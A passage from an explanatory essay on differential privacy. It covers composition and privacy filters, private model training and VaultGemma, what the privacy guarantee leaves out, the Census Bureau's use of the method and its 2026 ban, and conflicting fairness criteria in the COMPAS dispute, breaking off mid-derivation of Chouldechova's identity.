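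The protection a stated ε gives depends on which uses it covers. In another of Geambasu's examples, a company's terms and conditions ask users to let it compute and share statistics under differential privacy with ε = 0.1. If that figure covers everything the company will ever publish, agreeing raises the probability of any outcome for a user by at most about 11%. If it applies separately to each analysis, 100 analyses could bring the total ε to 10 under basic composition. Companies train many models on the same users' data, so a user would need to know which promise the company is making.

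### Choosing ε along the way

The composition theorems above let analysts choose their questions as they go, but Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, pointed out that these theorems require the publisher to fix the number of uses and the ε of each one in advance. Real analysts don't work like that, since they might, for example, keep asking for noisy counts until a count exceeds some threshold. Nobody can state the total ε beforehand, because there is no limit on how many counts this might take.

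Rogers and colleagues proposed a *privacy filter*, a rule that checks the proposed ε before each use and either lets the analysis continue or halts it. The entire interaction then stays within the privacy budget, however the analyst chooses her questions and ε values. For basic composition, the filter adds up the ε values and halts before the sum exceeds the budget. Putting those values into the advanced composition formula does not necessarily give a valid bound. Rogers and colleagues built a filter whose bound grows at the same √*k* rate but with larger constants, and *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (2022) later matched the constants too.

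An analyst may also want a running total of privacy loss without setting a limit. Rogers and colleagues call this a *privacy odometer* and prove that its bound must sometimes be slightly worse than a filter's. Without a preset limit, the total has to be valid whenever the analyst decides to stop, even if the losses happen to be unusually high at that moment.

### Thousands of steps in training a model

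Training a machine learning model privately is an extreme case of repeated use, because training may take thousands of small steps and each one uses the data. At each step, the computer takes a random batch of records, works out how each record would change the model to reduce its error, and adjusts the model by the average change. Private training caps the size of each record's change before averaging and adds normally distributed noise to the result. If the accountant covers all the noisy steps, it also covers the finished model, which is computed from their results without using the data again.

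For mechanisms that add normal noise, one number, μ, can describe the privacy loss. Telling whether Bob's record was used is at least as hard as telling whether a number came from a normal curve centred on 0 or one centred on μ, each with a standard deviation of 1. The total for several steps is √(μ₁² + μ₂² + …), so 10,000 steps at μ = 0.01 come to μ = 1. But this total leaves out the privacy gained by choosing batches at random. If each batch is a random 1% of the records, Bob's record affects only about one step in 100, and an observer doesn't know which. *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (Regehr, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that in a simplified training step, the smallest valid μ is the same however rarely his record enters a batch. An accountant that tracks only μ therefore overstates the loss and may stop the training too early.

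More exact accountants track the full probability distribution of the privacy loss and compute the distribution of its sum numerically. They work if the engineer fixes the training schedule in advance. If she wants to adjust the noise or the batch size after seeing how the model is doing, she needs a filter. The obvious filter computes the exact total privacy loss for the steps taken so far and stops training when the total would exceed the budget. Regehr and colleagues proved that this filter can fail, and *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (Tran, Koskela and colleagues, 2026) proved it independently.

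The failure can arise when neither of two plans is clearly more private than the other. Suppose that after the first step the engineer can continue in two ways, one that reveals more to an observer who insists on few false alarms and one that reveals more to an observer who tolerates many. Either plan might stay within the budget if she had chosen it beforehand. But if she chooses between them based on the first output, the combination can reveal more than the budget allows. Tran and colleagues constructed an example of this using the standard mechanism for private training.

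Regehr and colleagues also showed that when the budget is an ε and a δ, the true values exceed the intended ones by at most a factor that grows slowly, as a power of logarithms, with the number of rounds and with 1/ε and 1/δ. Filters that add up plain ε values, combine μ values, or use Rényi accounting, which tracks certain averages of the privacy loss, remain valid. Engineers who want to adapt as they train can use one of these filters, but the total will be less precise.

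### When the budget runs out

A publisher can use composition to calculate how fast the guarantee weakens, but cannot stop it from weakening. Suppose a hospital sets a total privacy budget of ε = 1. If it answers a single count, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.4 people. If it divides the budget equally among 100 counts, the standard deviation for each rises to 141 under basic composition, or about 77 under advanced composition with the same δ′ as before. Once the hospital has used up the budget, it must refuse further questions or raise the limit. Waiting doesn't restore the budget, because the hospital cannot withdraw answers it has already published. If it resets the budget to 1 every January, the guarantee for a patient whose record stays in the data for a decade weakens to a total ε of 10.

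Somebody also has to decide which questions to use the budget on, often before anyone knows which will matter. An alternative is to use it once to create a synthetic dataset, an artificial set of records that gives similar answers to the real one. Analysts can then ask as many questions about the synthetic data as they like without using more of the budget, since this is all further processing. Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan describe methods of this kind that can answer far more counting questions than there are people in the dataset. This is consistent with Dinur and Nissim's result because the errors are larger than √*n*. The running time also grows with the number of possible records, which becomes enormous when each record has many attributes.

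### The missing total across organizations

A privacy accountant tracks only its own organization's releases, while Alice's data may be in dozens of databases. Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan wanted their theorems to cover all the differentially private releases that involve her over her lifetime, and mathematically they do. If a hospital, a bank, an employer, a phone company and a tax office each publish with ε = 1, the combined ε is at most 5. Even though each organization met its own guarantee, their releases together could raise a 1% suspicion that they had used her data to 60%.

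Basic composition suggests that a person who expects to appear in *k* releases should insist on an ε below 1/*k* for each. Alice can't do this, because she doesn't know *k* and has little say over ε. Ganta and colleagues observed in 2008 that it was becoming harder to track every organization that publishes data about a given person. Nobody adds up the ε values for Alice's releases, and organizations that publish without differential privacy have no ε to include. A central register could be used to total the ε values that do exist, but it would have to record which organizations hold data about each person, which can itself be sensitive.

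## What differential privacy leaves out of privacy

Even if somebody added up every ε that concerns Alice, the total would only limit how much her records affect what organizations publish. Many privacy complaints are about something other than that effect. Defenders of the definition often reply that it was never meant to address those complaints. They are usually right, but that doesn't help Alice much if a company has told her that it protects her privacy.

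### Context

In 2004 Helen Nissenbaum proposed *contextual integrity*, the theory that privacy means information flowing in ways that suit the social setting. In *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2024), Benthall and Cummings describe each of a setting's norms by five things: the sender, the receiver, the person concerned, the kind of information, and the condition under which it may flow. For example, a family doctor may send a patient's medical record to a specialist when the patient asks for a referral. Sending the same record to the patient's employer is a violation. Under the theory, preventing patients from telling their doctors about their health is also a violation, so blocking or blurring every flow is not a safe default.

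ε expresses none of this. A clinic could give a count of its HIV patients, with ε = 0.1, to an epidemiologist or to a landlord, and the guarantee would be the same. Benthall and Cummings grant that this neutrality can be a strength, since engineers can apply the definition anywhere without first settling what the norms are. But somebody still has to decide whether differential privacy suits the setting, who should add the noise and how large ε should be.

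They propose adding a sixth item to the norm, a technical description of the flow such as "randomized response with ε = 1/2". A norm can then allow a flow at one ε and forbid it at another. They apply this to the US census, where the original five items are not enough to distinguish differential privacy from the older method of swapping records. They leave the choice of ε for each setting to future work.

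*PIMENTO* (2026) turns the idea into software. People still have to agree on the norms, which the software translates from ordinary language into database views. These are stored queries that return only the permitted data, and the software combines them with differential privacy. The paper also uses the norms to reconsider which datasets count as neighbouring, aiming to add less noise.

### Collection and use

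A hospital that adds Laplace noise to a count is using the *central model*, in which a trusted organization holds everyone's true records and promises to publish only the outputs of differentially private mechanisms. The inequality restricts only what the organization publishes. A company could record everywhere its customers go, let its staff browse the records, use them to set each customer's prices, and still publish statistics that satisfy the definition with ε = 0.1. The statistics would still satisfy it if a thief copied the raw database.

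Defenders of differential privacy can point to the *local model*, in which people add noise to their own data before sending it, as in randomized response. The company collecting the data never holds the true answers, but its statistics are much less accurate. The local model also doesn't settle whether the company should ask the question or what it may do with the answers.

For some data, any sharing violates privacy. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) mentions Crisis Text Line, a helpline for people in distress, which admitted sharing data to help a for-profit company train language models for customer service. Differentially private training could have made the resulting models less likely to repeat someone's messages, but it would not have answered the objection that people wrote those messages to a counsellor.

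A trained model can also harm people whose data was not used to train it. The blogger isaacyclai points out that a language model trained with perfect differential privacy could still carry out the attack by Lermen and colleagues, which matched anonymous posts to named profiles.

### Inferences about groups

Suppose a lender learns from a differentially private study (ε = 0.1) that people who buy groceries late at night default more often, and raises interest rates for all of them. A night-shift nurse who shops late and has never missed a payment now pays more. The definition permits this by design, just as it permits the inference about smokers.

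Frank McSherry, one of the definition's inventors, doubts that such cases are about privacy, because people would reach the same conclusion with or without the individual's data. He made the point in comments on *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data*, a blog post by Liu, Chakraborty and Mittal. Scholars of group privacy take a broader view. They stress, as Benthall and Cummings explain, that data about one person supports inferences about others who share the relevant characteristics, which makes it hard to say whose data it is.

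McSherry has the better case about the definition, because limiting what anyone may learn about night shoppers would limit research. The nurse still has a grievance, but a rule about which facts lenders may use would address it better than adding noise would.

### People whose records are linked

A person's secrets are often in other people's records as well as their own. For example, a care home might have 100 residents who are either all infected or all uninfected. If the local health authority publishes a count of cases with ε = 0.1, the noise is about 14 people, but an outbreak at the home adds 100 to the count. An attacker who knows roughly how many cases to expect elsewhere can therefore tell whether Bob, a resident, is infected, even though removing his record would change the count by at most one.

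Liu and colleagues demonstrated a less extreme version with data from Gowalla, a location-sharing social network. They used information about a user's social ties to infer the user's location from differentially private answers. They concluded that differential privacy implicitly assumes that records are independent. McSherry objected that it makes no such assumption. The guarantee concerns the consequences of a person's taking part, and it holds however closely the records are related. In his terms, it conceals the data that comes *from* each individual but not all the data *about* each individual.

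*Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (Tschantz, Sen and Datta, 2017) makes this distinction precise. Ada and her son Byron both join a survey about a genetic disease. Changing only Ada's entry in the database changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. But changing her genes before Byron's birth could change both entries, and the limit would then be e^(2ε). Differential privacy therefore limits the causal effect of a data point, however the records are related, but not how strongly the output is correlated with facts about Ada.

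That stronger protection requires assumptions. Kifer and Machanavajjhala proved a "no free lunch" theorem in 2011. As Machanavajjhala (2012) summarized it in a lecture, nobody can guarantee both privacy and any usefulness without assuming something about how the data arose and what the attacker knows. Differential privacy avoids this limit because its guarantee is weaker.

One remedy is to treat linked people as a single record. The noise then grows in proportion to the size of the group. Protecting the care home's 100 residents together at ε = 0.1 would raise the noise from 14 people to about 1,400. *Making Sense of Private Advertising* (2025) calls the noise unmanageable as groups grow.

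The *Pufferfish* framework is more flexible. *Pufferfish Privacy Mechanisms for Correlated Data* (2016) explains that the publisher lists the possible secrets, the pairs of secrets that an observer must not be able to tell apart ("Bob is infected" and "Bob is not infected"), and a set of probability distributions that could plausibly have produced the data. For every distribution on the list, each output must be about equally likely under both secrets in a pair. If the records are only loosely related, this can require much less noise than treating the whole group as one record. But the publisher must again guess what attackers believe, and the guarantee doesn't cover distributions missing from the list. Liu and colleagues propose a related method and concede that it requires knowing exactly how strongly the records are linked.

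Even perfect knowledge of the links wouldn't settle who gets to decide whether data is shared. Bob may want his genome kept secret while his sister wants to give hers to researchers. McSherry asks whether people have the right to protect their own secrets by stopping a relative from contributing data.

### Secrets in text

Each row in a table of patients is about one patient, but text has no such rows. If the protected unit is a word or a sentence, the guarantee hides little beyond a password or an identity number. Brown and colleagues think the unit should be everything one user wrote, but show that even this is not enough. For example, if Alice texts Bob about her divorce and Bob texts Charlie about it, removing all of Alice's messages still leaves the secret in Bob's.

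If *k* people's messages contain a secret, the guarantee for the secret weakens from ε to *k*ε. This is a problem because widely shared information can still be sensitive. About 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of financial documents, for a year before they published anything. If someone had trained a model on their emails with ε = 0.1 per journalist, the bound for the whole investigation would have been ε = 30, which is practically no protection. Deleting duplicate messages wouldn't have helped much, since the journalists would have described the same secret in different words.

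Brown and colleagues would ideally like a guarantee for each secret instead of each user. Someone would then have to find every passage that reveals the secret, including a question to Alice about custody of her children. Differential privacy became attractive partly because it spares engineers such judgements. Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train language models only on text that people meant to be public, and should limit any further training on private text to a model that only its owner uses. They accept that training with differential privacy is better for a user than ordinary training, and that actual leakage is often well below the proven limit.

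### VaultGemma

Google's *VaultGemma* (2025), a language model with a billion parameters, shows how much a privacy guarantee depends on the unit it protects. Google trained the model with differential privacy from the start, at ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The unit is a sequence of 1,024 *tokens* (words or pieces of words), and Google assembled the sequences by packing short documents together and splitting long ones. Someone who thought there was a 1% chance that a particular sequence was in the training data could raise that estimate to about 7% after examining the model.

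The guarantee for a document can be much weaker than the guarantee for a sequence. Google sampled some documents up to seven times, and its guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate units. By the *k*ε rule, a short document that appears in seven sequences has a bound of ε = 14, which is loose enough to allow a 1% suspicion to become near certainty. A long document is spread over even more sequences. There is no stated guarantee for a person such as Alice, because nobody knows how many sequences mention her.

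δ also deserves a look. The training data came to 13 trillion tokens, or roughly 12.7 billion sequences if they were all full, so δ is close to one divided by the number of sequences. That is the size Geambasu calls dangerous, although the normal noise in VaultGemma's training avoids the worst case.

Google's best evidence for VaultGemma is a practical test. Its researchers took about a million samples of training text, gave the model 50 tokens from each and compared its continuation with the next 50 tokens of the original. VaultGemma reproduced none of the originals, even allowing for small differences, while every earlier and later Gemma model in the comparison reproduced some. This is a real improvement in protection against copying, but the test would not detect a model that revealed Alice's divorce in new words.

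### Choosing and disclosing ε

The definition sets no maximum for ε, so it covers ε = 40 as well as ε = 0.01. According to Benthall and Cummings, early theoretical work suggested values such as 0.01 or 0.1, while practitioners have since preferred 1 to 8. They add that Apple faced a backlash when people suspected it of using 42. With ε = 42, the definition allows an observer's odds to change by a factor of more than 10¹⁸.

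They also describe the lack of guidance on choosing ε as one of the largest barriers to wider use. Theoretical papers typically state accuracy as a function of ε and advise readers to balance the two according to context. *Differential Privacy in Practice: Expose Your Epsilons!*, a 2019 article by Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan, calls for disclosing ε, which at least lets outsiders argue about the choice. But ε alone is not enough, as VaultGemma illustrates. A useful statement also gives δ, the protected unit, who adds the noise, and whether ε covers one release or all of them.

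Buyers of privacy software face the same difficulty. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published Near, Darais and colleagues' *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2025) to help organizations judge vendors' claims. In its announcement, NIST says that a lack of standards makes the technology harder to use well, and gives the example of a vendor who guarantees that nobody can re-identify anyone in a database. Differential privacy alone does not support that guarantee, especially when ε is large.

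Defenders of differential privacy can fairly reply that publishing ε at least lets others see when the guarantee is weak. An organization that protects privacy by deleting names has no comparable number to publish.

### Who loses accuracy

Small groups lose the most accuracy to added noise. Watson (2026), in *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI*, compares a group of 10,000 people with a group of 100 and says that the smaller one has ten times as much relative noise. But her own formulas give a hundredfold difference for the noise in a published percentage. At ε = 0.1, it is about 0.14 percentage points for the larger group and 14 points for the smaller. The factor of ten is right if we compare the noise with ordinary sampling error, which is also larger in small groups. The dispute over census data involves the same problem.

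Differentially private machine learning can have a similar effect. It caps how much each record can influence the model, and the cap most restricts records unlike the majority, which tend to produce the largest changes. Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov reported in 2019 that private training reduced accuracy most for underrepresented groups.

Later evidence is less clear. Watson cites experiments by Pannekoek and Spigler on a standard set of census records as showing that privacy makes models less fair. The experiments measured the gap between two groups in the share receiving a positive prediction. For a neural network, the gap was 13.1 percentage points with ordinary training and 13.6 with private training at ε = 0.1, a difference well within the variation between runs. For a simpler model, the gap shrank from 15.8 points to 8.8 with private training, while accuracy fell from 84% to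 63%. Because the gap doesn't measure how often the predictions are right for each group, these figures are poor evidence about unequal accuracy either way.

VaultGemma loses more accuracy on some subjects than on others. It scored 46% on a test of reasoning about social situations, close to the 49% of the non-private Gemma 3 model of the same size, but only 11% on a trivia quiz where Gemma 3 scored 40%. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) also found it less accurate when writing about AI, with an average factuality score of 43% against 52%. Gemma 3 is a newer design, so privacy may not explain the whole difference. Private training would still be expected to hurt trivia most, because it limits what a model can learn from any few sequences, and obscure facts appear in only a few. Facts about small communities are probably often this rare in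 the training data.

A publisher can reduce the error for a small group by collecting more data about its members or by using more of the privacy budget on them. Either choice gives people who are already easier to single out less privacy.

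## Differential privacy at the US Census Bureau, 2020 to 2026

The US Census Bureau used differential privacy to protect the detailed figures from the 2020 census, which states use to draw voting districts. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce, which oversees the Bureau, banned the method, although nobody had found a mistake in the mathematics. The Bureau could use the theorems to calculate how much privacy a given amount of noise would provide, but not to determine how accurate the figures should be, who should decide that, or whether people would trust numbers it had deliberately altered.

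### Rebuilding the 2010 records

Federal law requires the Bureau to keep its respondents anonymous. In 2010 it relied mainly on *swapping*, exchanging the locations of some households before producing any counts. It still considered the swapped records too sensitive to publish individually, and released only a 10% sample that placed people in areas of at least 100,000 residents. But it published counts for every census block, including blocks with a single resident. Like other statistical agencies, it assumed totals reveal much less than records do.

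*A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption. The Bureau had published more than 150 billion statistics in 180 sets of tables, and the attack used 34 of those sets. One block in Yankton, South Dakota, had a single resident, whose census record can be put together from three tables. One table gives his race as White, another gives his sex and an age of 25 to 29, and a third shows that he was not Hispanic.

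For a larger block, a computer searches for a list of people that fits every published count, much as Dinur and Nissim's attacker looked for guesses that fitted every answer. Only one list of 16 people fits the counts for one block in Jefferson County, Alabama. It contains one man aged 67 to 69, so anyone who knows that a man on the block is 68 can read off the race and ethnicity in his record. An attacker can also prove that no other list fits, without seeing any confidential data. Abowd and colleagues found that only one list was possible for 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people. With ages grouped into narrow bands, at most 20.1% of the reconstructed records nationwide could differ from the swapped file.

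These lists have no names, so the team matched them to files of names, addresses, sexes and birth dates, then checked the results against people's real census answers. The people most at risk were the only ones of their sex and age on the block and differed in race or ethnicity from most of their neighbours. In the blocks with a single possible list, the attack inferred the race and ethnicity of 3.4 million such people with 95% accuracy. A real attacker's success would have depended on the quality of the names file. Only 37% of the records in commercial files from around 2010 matched the census on a person's block, sex and age.

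Some social scientists, including the demographer Steven Ruggles, objected that the method did no better than guessing. A guess is often right for people who resemble their neighbours. But guessing the most common race and ethnicity on the block is wrong for all of the 3.4 million, so the attack must have succeeded because their own records were in the tables. This reply uses the same comparison as differential privacy, between what an observer can infer with a person's record and without it. *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023) defends that comparison, but also concludes that no measure of disclosure risk has every desirable property. A critic can therefore accept all of the team's figures and still prefer another measure.

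*Escalation of Commitment* (2024) instead disputes the Bureau's explanation that advances in technology had weakened swapping. It recovers the sex, age group, race and ethnicity of over 90% of the population using a few tables and simple arithmetic, and argues that the Bureau probably knew this was possible in 2010. *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022) gives this some support, quoting the Bureau's own policy committee as writing in 2010 that "the problem of block population size and disclosure avoidance is real". This may cast doubt on the Bureau's explanation, but it gives little reason to think the 2010 tables were safer.

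### Noise at six levels

For the 2020 census, the Bureau added random noise to counts at six levels: the nation, states, counties, tracts, block groups and blocks. As *Impacts of census differential privacy for small-area disease mapping* explains, the amount of noise within a level was the same for large and small counts, so small counts had larger relative errors. The Bureau then adjusted the noisy figures so that the levels agreed and no count was negative. This adjustment did not weaken the privacy guarantee because it was done after the noise was added.

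The Bureau left each state's total population exact, because those totals determine how many seats the state gets in Congress. Strictly speaking, this violates the definition of differential privacy, which rules out exact counts. The guarantee can still cover the contents of Bob's record, because changing his age, his race or his block within the state does not change the state's total. The exception was a political and legal choice, and the engineers had to adapt the mathematics to it.

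The Bureau disclosed a total ε of 19.61, according to *The Stolen 2020 Census*, an article in amuse on X, a newsletter hostile to the Bureau. At that value, an observer's odds could change by a factor of about 330 million. But this total is a worst case across all six levels, and each level gets only a share of it. If the Bureau had split it evenly and simply added up the losses, each level would have had an ε of about 3.3, which limits the change in odds from that level alone to a factor of about 26. An uneven split lets the Bureau make some levels more accurate by making others less accurate, for example by favoring tracts over blocks. The choice of split depends on which figures people need most, so it can't be derived from a theorem.

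Critics could therefore complain about both too much noise and too little privacy, and *Escalation of Commitment* does both. It calls the 2020 figures inaccurate and inconsistent, and repeats the charge, taken from an article by Dwork and her co-authors, that differential privacy delivers "privacy in name only". A proof with ε = 19.61 doesn't refute that charge. Experiments provide a better answer. Abowd and colleagues report that the 2020 system defeats reconstruction-based attacks, while suppression or stronger swapping would either leave people exposed or damage the redistricting data too much. Like Google's copying test on VaultGemma, this evidence covers only the attacks that researchers tried and cannot rule out better ones.

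The newsletter also objects that no statute set ε and that a small internal committee chose it. This objection is reasonable, although the article's title is false. Bureau officials had also chosen how many households to swap in 2010, and the Bureau kept that number secret. Publishing ε showed outsiders that officials were giving up accuracy to protect privacy, as they had for decades, and gave people a specific number to object to.

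### Counts as facts and as estimates

Many data users objected for practical reasons. Dyrting, Flaxman and Sharygin (2022) warned in *Reconstruction of age distributions from differentially private census data* that noise could make the figures less useful for small areas and minority populations. Planners use age distributions to estimate demand for services, and health researchers use them to calculate death rates. Dyrting and colleagues looked for ways to smooth the noisy figures, which does not weaken privacy because it only processes them further. Smoothing can make an age distribution more plausible, but it cannot recover the exact number of five-year-olds in a village.

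In 2022, the researchers danah boyd and Jayshree Sarathy traced the dispute to different ideas of what census numbers are. Adding noise looks like falsification to someone who regards a block count as a record of who lived there, while someone who regards it as an estimate will want to compare the new error with the existing errors. The existing errors were sizable. About a tenth of the records in the 2010 census were too incomplete for the Bureau to link to a particular person, or contained answers that it had filled in statistically.

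Ryan Steed, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, made that comparison for school funding in *Policy Impacts of Statistical Uncertainty and Privacy*. The paper found that noise from a possible differentially private mechanism would misdirect some money, but that existing data errors already misdirect much more, which particularly disadvantages marginalized groups. This finding doesn't oblige a school district to accept an additional error, especially one that officials introduced deliberately.

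### The 2026 order

The Commerce Department's ban, Department Administrative Order 216-26, took effect on 4 June 2026. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) defines *noise infusion* as modifying a dataset by adding random values to some entries, and forbids it in all statistical products of the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Both agencies must now prefer *coarsening*, which means publishing less detail by rounding, grouping or giving ranges. They may withhold figures (*suppression*) only as a last resort, when the law prohibits coarsening or coarsening would substantially defeat a product's accuracy or usability.

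The order also rules out swapping, the Bureau's main method in 2010. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* counts both swapping and synthetic data as noise infusion. Desfontaines's *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* points out that the swapping used from 1990 to 2010 was also random. The Bureau must therefore protect the 2030 census without the main methods it used in the last four censuses.

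The Bureau's stated reason is that noise raised concerns about the accuracy and trustworthiness of its statistics, and that accuracy now comes first. A Commerce Department spokesperson said that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had undermined confidence in the figures. According to MTPR's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), she did not respond when NPR asked for examples. Brookings' *What's the noise?* reports supporters' more general argument that the older methods are more transparent and easier to understand. This argument has some force, since anyone can see that a table gives ages in ten-year bands, while few people can judge what ε = 19.61 means.

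Some of the distrust came from a false claim. In October 2025 Senator Jim Banks of Indiana said that the privacy method had miscounted 14 states and given Democrats extra seats in Congress. The state totals contained no noise, so the method could not have done either. Ruggles, despite his criticism of the reconstruction experiment, told the news site Talking Points Memo that neither differential privacy nor swapping could affect the division of seats. Talking Points Memo's *How a Baseless, Right-Wing Social Media Panic Led to Dramatic Changes* reports that Banks's post had more than 8.5 million views. The mathematics refuted the claim about seats, but that doesn't restore trust among people who never see the refutation or who object to altered numbers regardless.

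### What coarsening can protect

In *An American privacy emergency*, a post co-signed by other leading researchers, Dwork (2026) predicts that the order will lead to fewer or less useful statistics, weaker privacy protection, or both. Reconstruction theory supports her prediction. Dinur and Nissim's theorem applies to inexact answers whatever the source of the error, so rounding the counts does not by itself prevent reconstruction. Publishers also use coarsening to produce k-anonymous tables, which have the weaknesses that Ganta and colleagues exposed. Salil Vadhan, a computer scientist who advised the Bureau, says that people can often reverse coarsening and suppression.

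The Bureau can still protect people if it publishes much less. Abowd told NPR that coarsening would drastically reduce detail and require the Bureau to redesign its 2030 redistricting data completely, and that most political mapmakers would probably find the result unusable. Beth Jarosz, of the Association of Public Data Users, said the Bureau might be unable to publish data for counties with only a couple of hundred people. In August 2026, Bureau officials told a statistics conference that they would have to withdraw entire datasets, according to notes described in Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*. They denied that the policy had political aims. One official added that small populations are the hardest to protect and have suffered most from past protections, which is true of both noise and suppression.

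Losing a table altogether may be worse for a user than getting a noisy one, but how much worse depends on how the noise affects the user's conclusions. Steed, Alessandro Acquisti and Eduardo Abraham Schnadower Mustri retested 303 findings from 93 published social science studies with noise added. MIT Sloan's October 2026 announcement of their results, *New research finds privacy protections preserve most social science findings*, reports that about 91% of the conclusions held at commonly used settings and 77% under much stronger protection. An earlier and smaller test, *Epistemic Parity* (2022), had mixed results.

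The new study is good evidence that public statistics can still be useful for research after noise is added, but weaker evidence about redistricting or local planning. Social scientists often look for patterns across many places, where random errors partly cancel, whereas a town planning a school needs its own figure to be right. Even for research, somebody has to decide whether privacy is worth losing nine findings in a hundred.

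### Timetable

The order applies only to new products, so the published 2020 census figures stand. The Bureau plans to release a demonstration product for the 2030 census in mid-2027 and ask for public comment on it. It expects to finish changing its methods for the American Community Survey, its large annual household survey, by 2029. Outside researchers who work with confidential records in federal research data centres may still use other methods in their own reports. A new administration could revoke the order before the 2030 census, though by then preparations will be well advanced.

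In August 2026 the Bureau postponed the survey's first results for 2025 while it adapted to the order. It published them at the end of October, six weeks later than usual. The survey's long-time head left on 13 November. Talking Points Memo's *A Critical Census Bureau Survey Is in Limbo* cites conflicting accounts of whether she had clashed with political appointees over the ban. The next results would normally come out in December, but the Bureau's calendar gives no date for them.

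## Statistical fairness criteria and the proof that they conflict

The best-known dispute about fair algorithms concerned COMPAS, a commercial program that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. The two sides used different measures of fairness and both calculated them correctly, whereas people who disagreed about the census figures could agree on what ε measured. Courts in many parts of the United States have used COMPAS scores in decisions about pretrial release, sentencing and parole. The program bases its scores on a questionnaire that covers matters such as earlier arrests, employment and housing but does not ask about race.

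In 2016 a team of investigative journalists reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how they reached that conclusion. They obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and searched public records for new arrests over the following two years. They treated any score of 5 or above, which COMPAS labels medium or high risk, as a prediction that the defendant would reoffend. Their counts give these figures:

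| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| Share flagged by COMPAS | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of flagged defendants who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS had flagged Black people almost twice as often as white people. It had also failed to flag white people far more often than Black people among those who were arrested again.

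Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, rejected the charge of bias. Its *Response to ProPublica* relied on the kind of comparison in the last row, where a flag is right about equally often in both groups. In a separate rebuttal, Flores and colleagues showed that at each score from 1 to 10, roughly the same share of Black and white defendants reoffended. ProPublica answered that the company took the view of its customers, mainly judges, and that the test looked very different to defendants it had wrongly classified as future criminals.

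According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the journalists' dataset mistakenly included too many reoffenders, which made the overall reoffending rate 45.1% instead of 36.2%. The base rates in the table and the figures in its last row are therefore too high. But the mistake barely affects the false positive and false negative rates, because the first is calculated only from people who didn't reoffend and the second only from people who did. The difference the journalists reported remains after the correction.

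### Which complaint each criterion answers

A *statistical fairness criterion* requires some rate of this kind to be equal across groups. Researchers have proposed many, but the argument over COMPAS mostly involves four.

*Demographic parity*, also called statistical parity, requires the classifier to flag or accept the same share of each group. It addresses the concern that one group gets fewer loans or is jailed more often, but it ignores whether the predictions are correct. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *When worlds collide* describes two hypothetical groups of 100 applicants, with 90 qualified people in the blue group and 10 in the orange group. A program that accepts 32 people from each satisfies demographic parity, yet in the example it rejects 59 of the 90 qualified blue applicants and only 2 of the 10 qualified orange ones. A program that made no mistakes would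 violate the criterion, since it would accept 90 people from one group and 10 from the other.

*Equal error rates* avoid this problem by requiring the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate in every group. A perfect predictor passes this test even when base rates differ, as *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) explains. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed the criterion for this reason, under the name *equalized odds*. It answers the complaint of a defendant who would have stayed out of trouble but faced a higher risk of being wrongly flagged than similar defendants in another group. The paper also proposes a weaker version, *equal opportunity*, which covers only people who deserve the favourable outcome, such as applicants who would repay a loan.

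*Equal predictive value* matters to people who have to act on a prediction. It requires the *positive predictive value*, or PPV, to be the same for each group. The PPV is the share of positive predictions that turn out right, such as the two thirds of flagged loan applicants who would have defaulted. If it differs between groups, a judge has reason to take a flag more seriously for one group than for the other. The PPV can differ even when error rates are equal. In another example from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, a program rejects half of the qualified applicants and accepts a fifth of the unqualified ones in both groups. Of the people it accepts, 45 of 47 in the blue group are qualified, but only 5 of 23 in the orange group. An employer who noticed this would start to doubt every orange applicant the program recommended.

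*Calibration* applies the same idea to scores. In every group, 70% of the people with a score of 70% should have the outcome. This addresses the complaint that the same score means different things for different groups. COMPAS scores are not probabilities, so the tool's defenders claimed only that each score went with about the same reoffending rate in both groups. Calibration doesn't guarantee equal predictive value once someone chooses a cutoff. If the flagged defendants in one group mostly have scores of 5 and those in another mostly have scores of 9, a larger share of flagged defendants will reoffend in the second group, even though each score goes with the same reoffending rate in both.

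All four criteria compare groups, unlike individual fairness, which requires similar people to get similar chances. An auditor can also check all four easily, because doing so requires only the predictions and the outcomes, not access to the program's inner workings.

### An identity that links the rates

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used an argument based on counting to show that if Northpointe's reply was true of COMPAS, something like the journalists' complaint had to be true as well.

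Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*. The number who will reoffend is *pN*. The classifier misses a share of them equal to the false negative rate (FNR), so it correctly flags *pN*(1 − FNR) people. A share PPV of all its flags are correct, so for every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these gives the number of false positives. The false positive rate (FPR) is that number divided by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who will not reoffend, so *N* cancels:

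FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · (1 − FNR)

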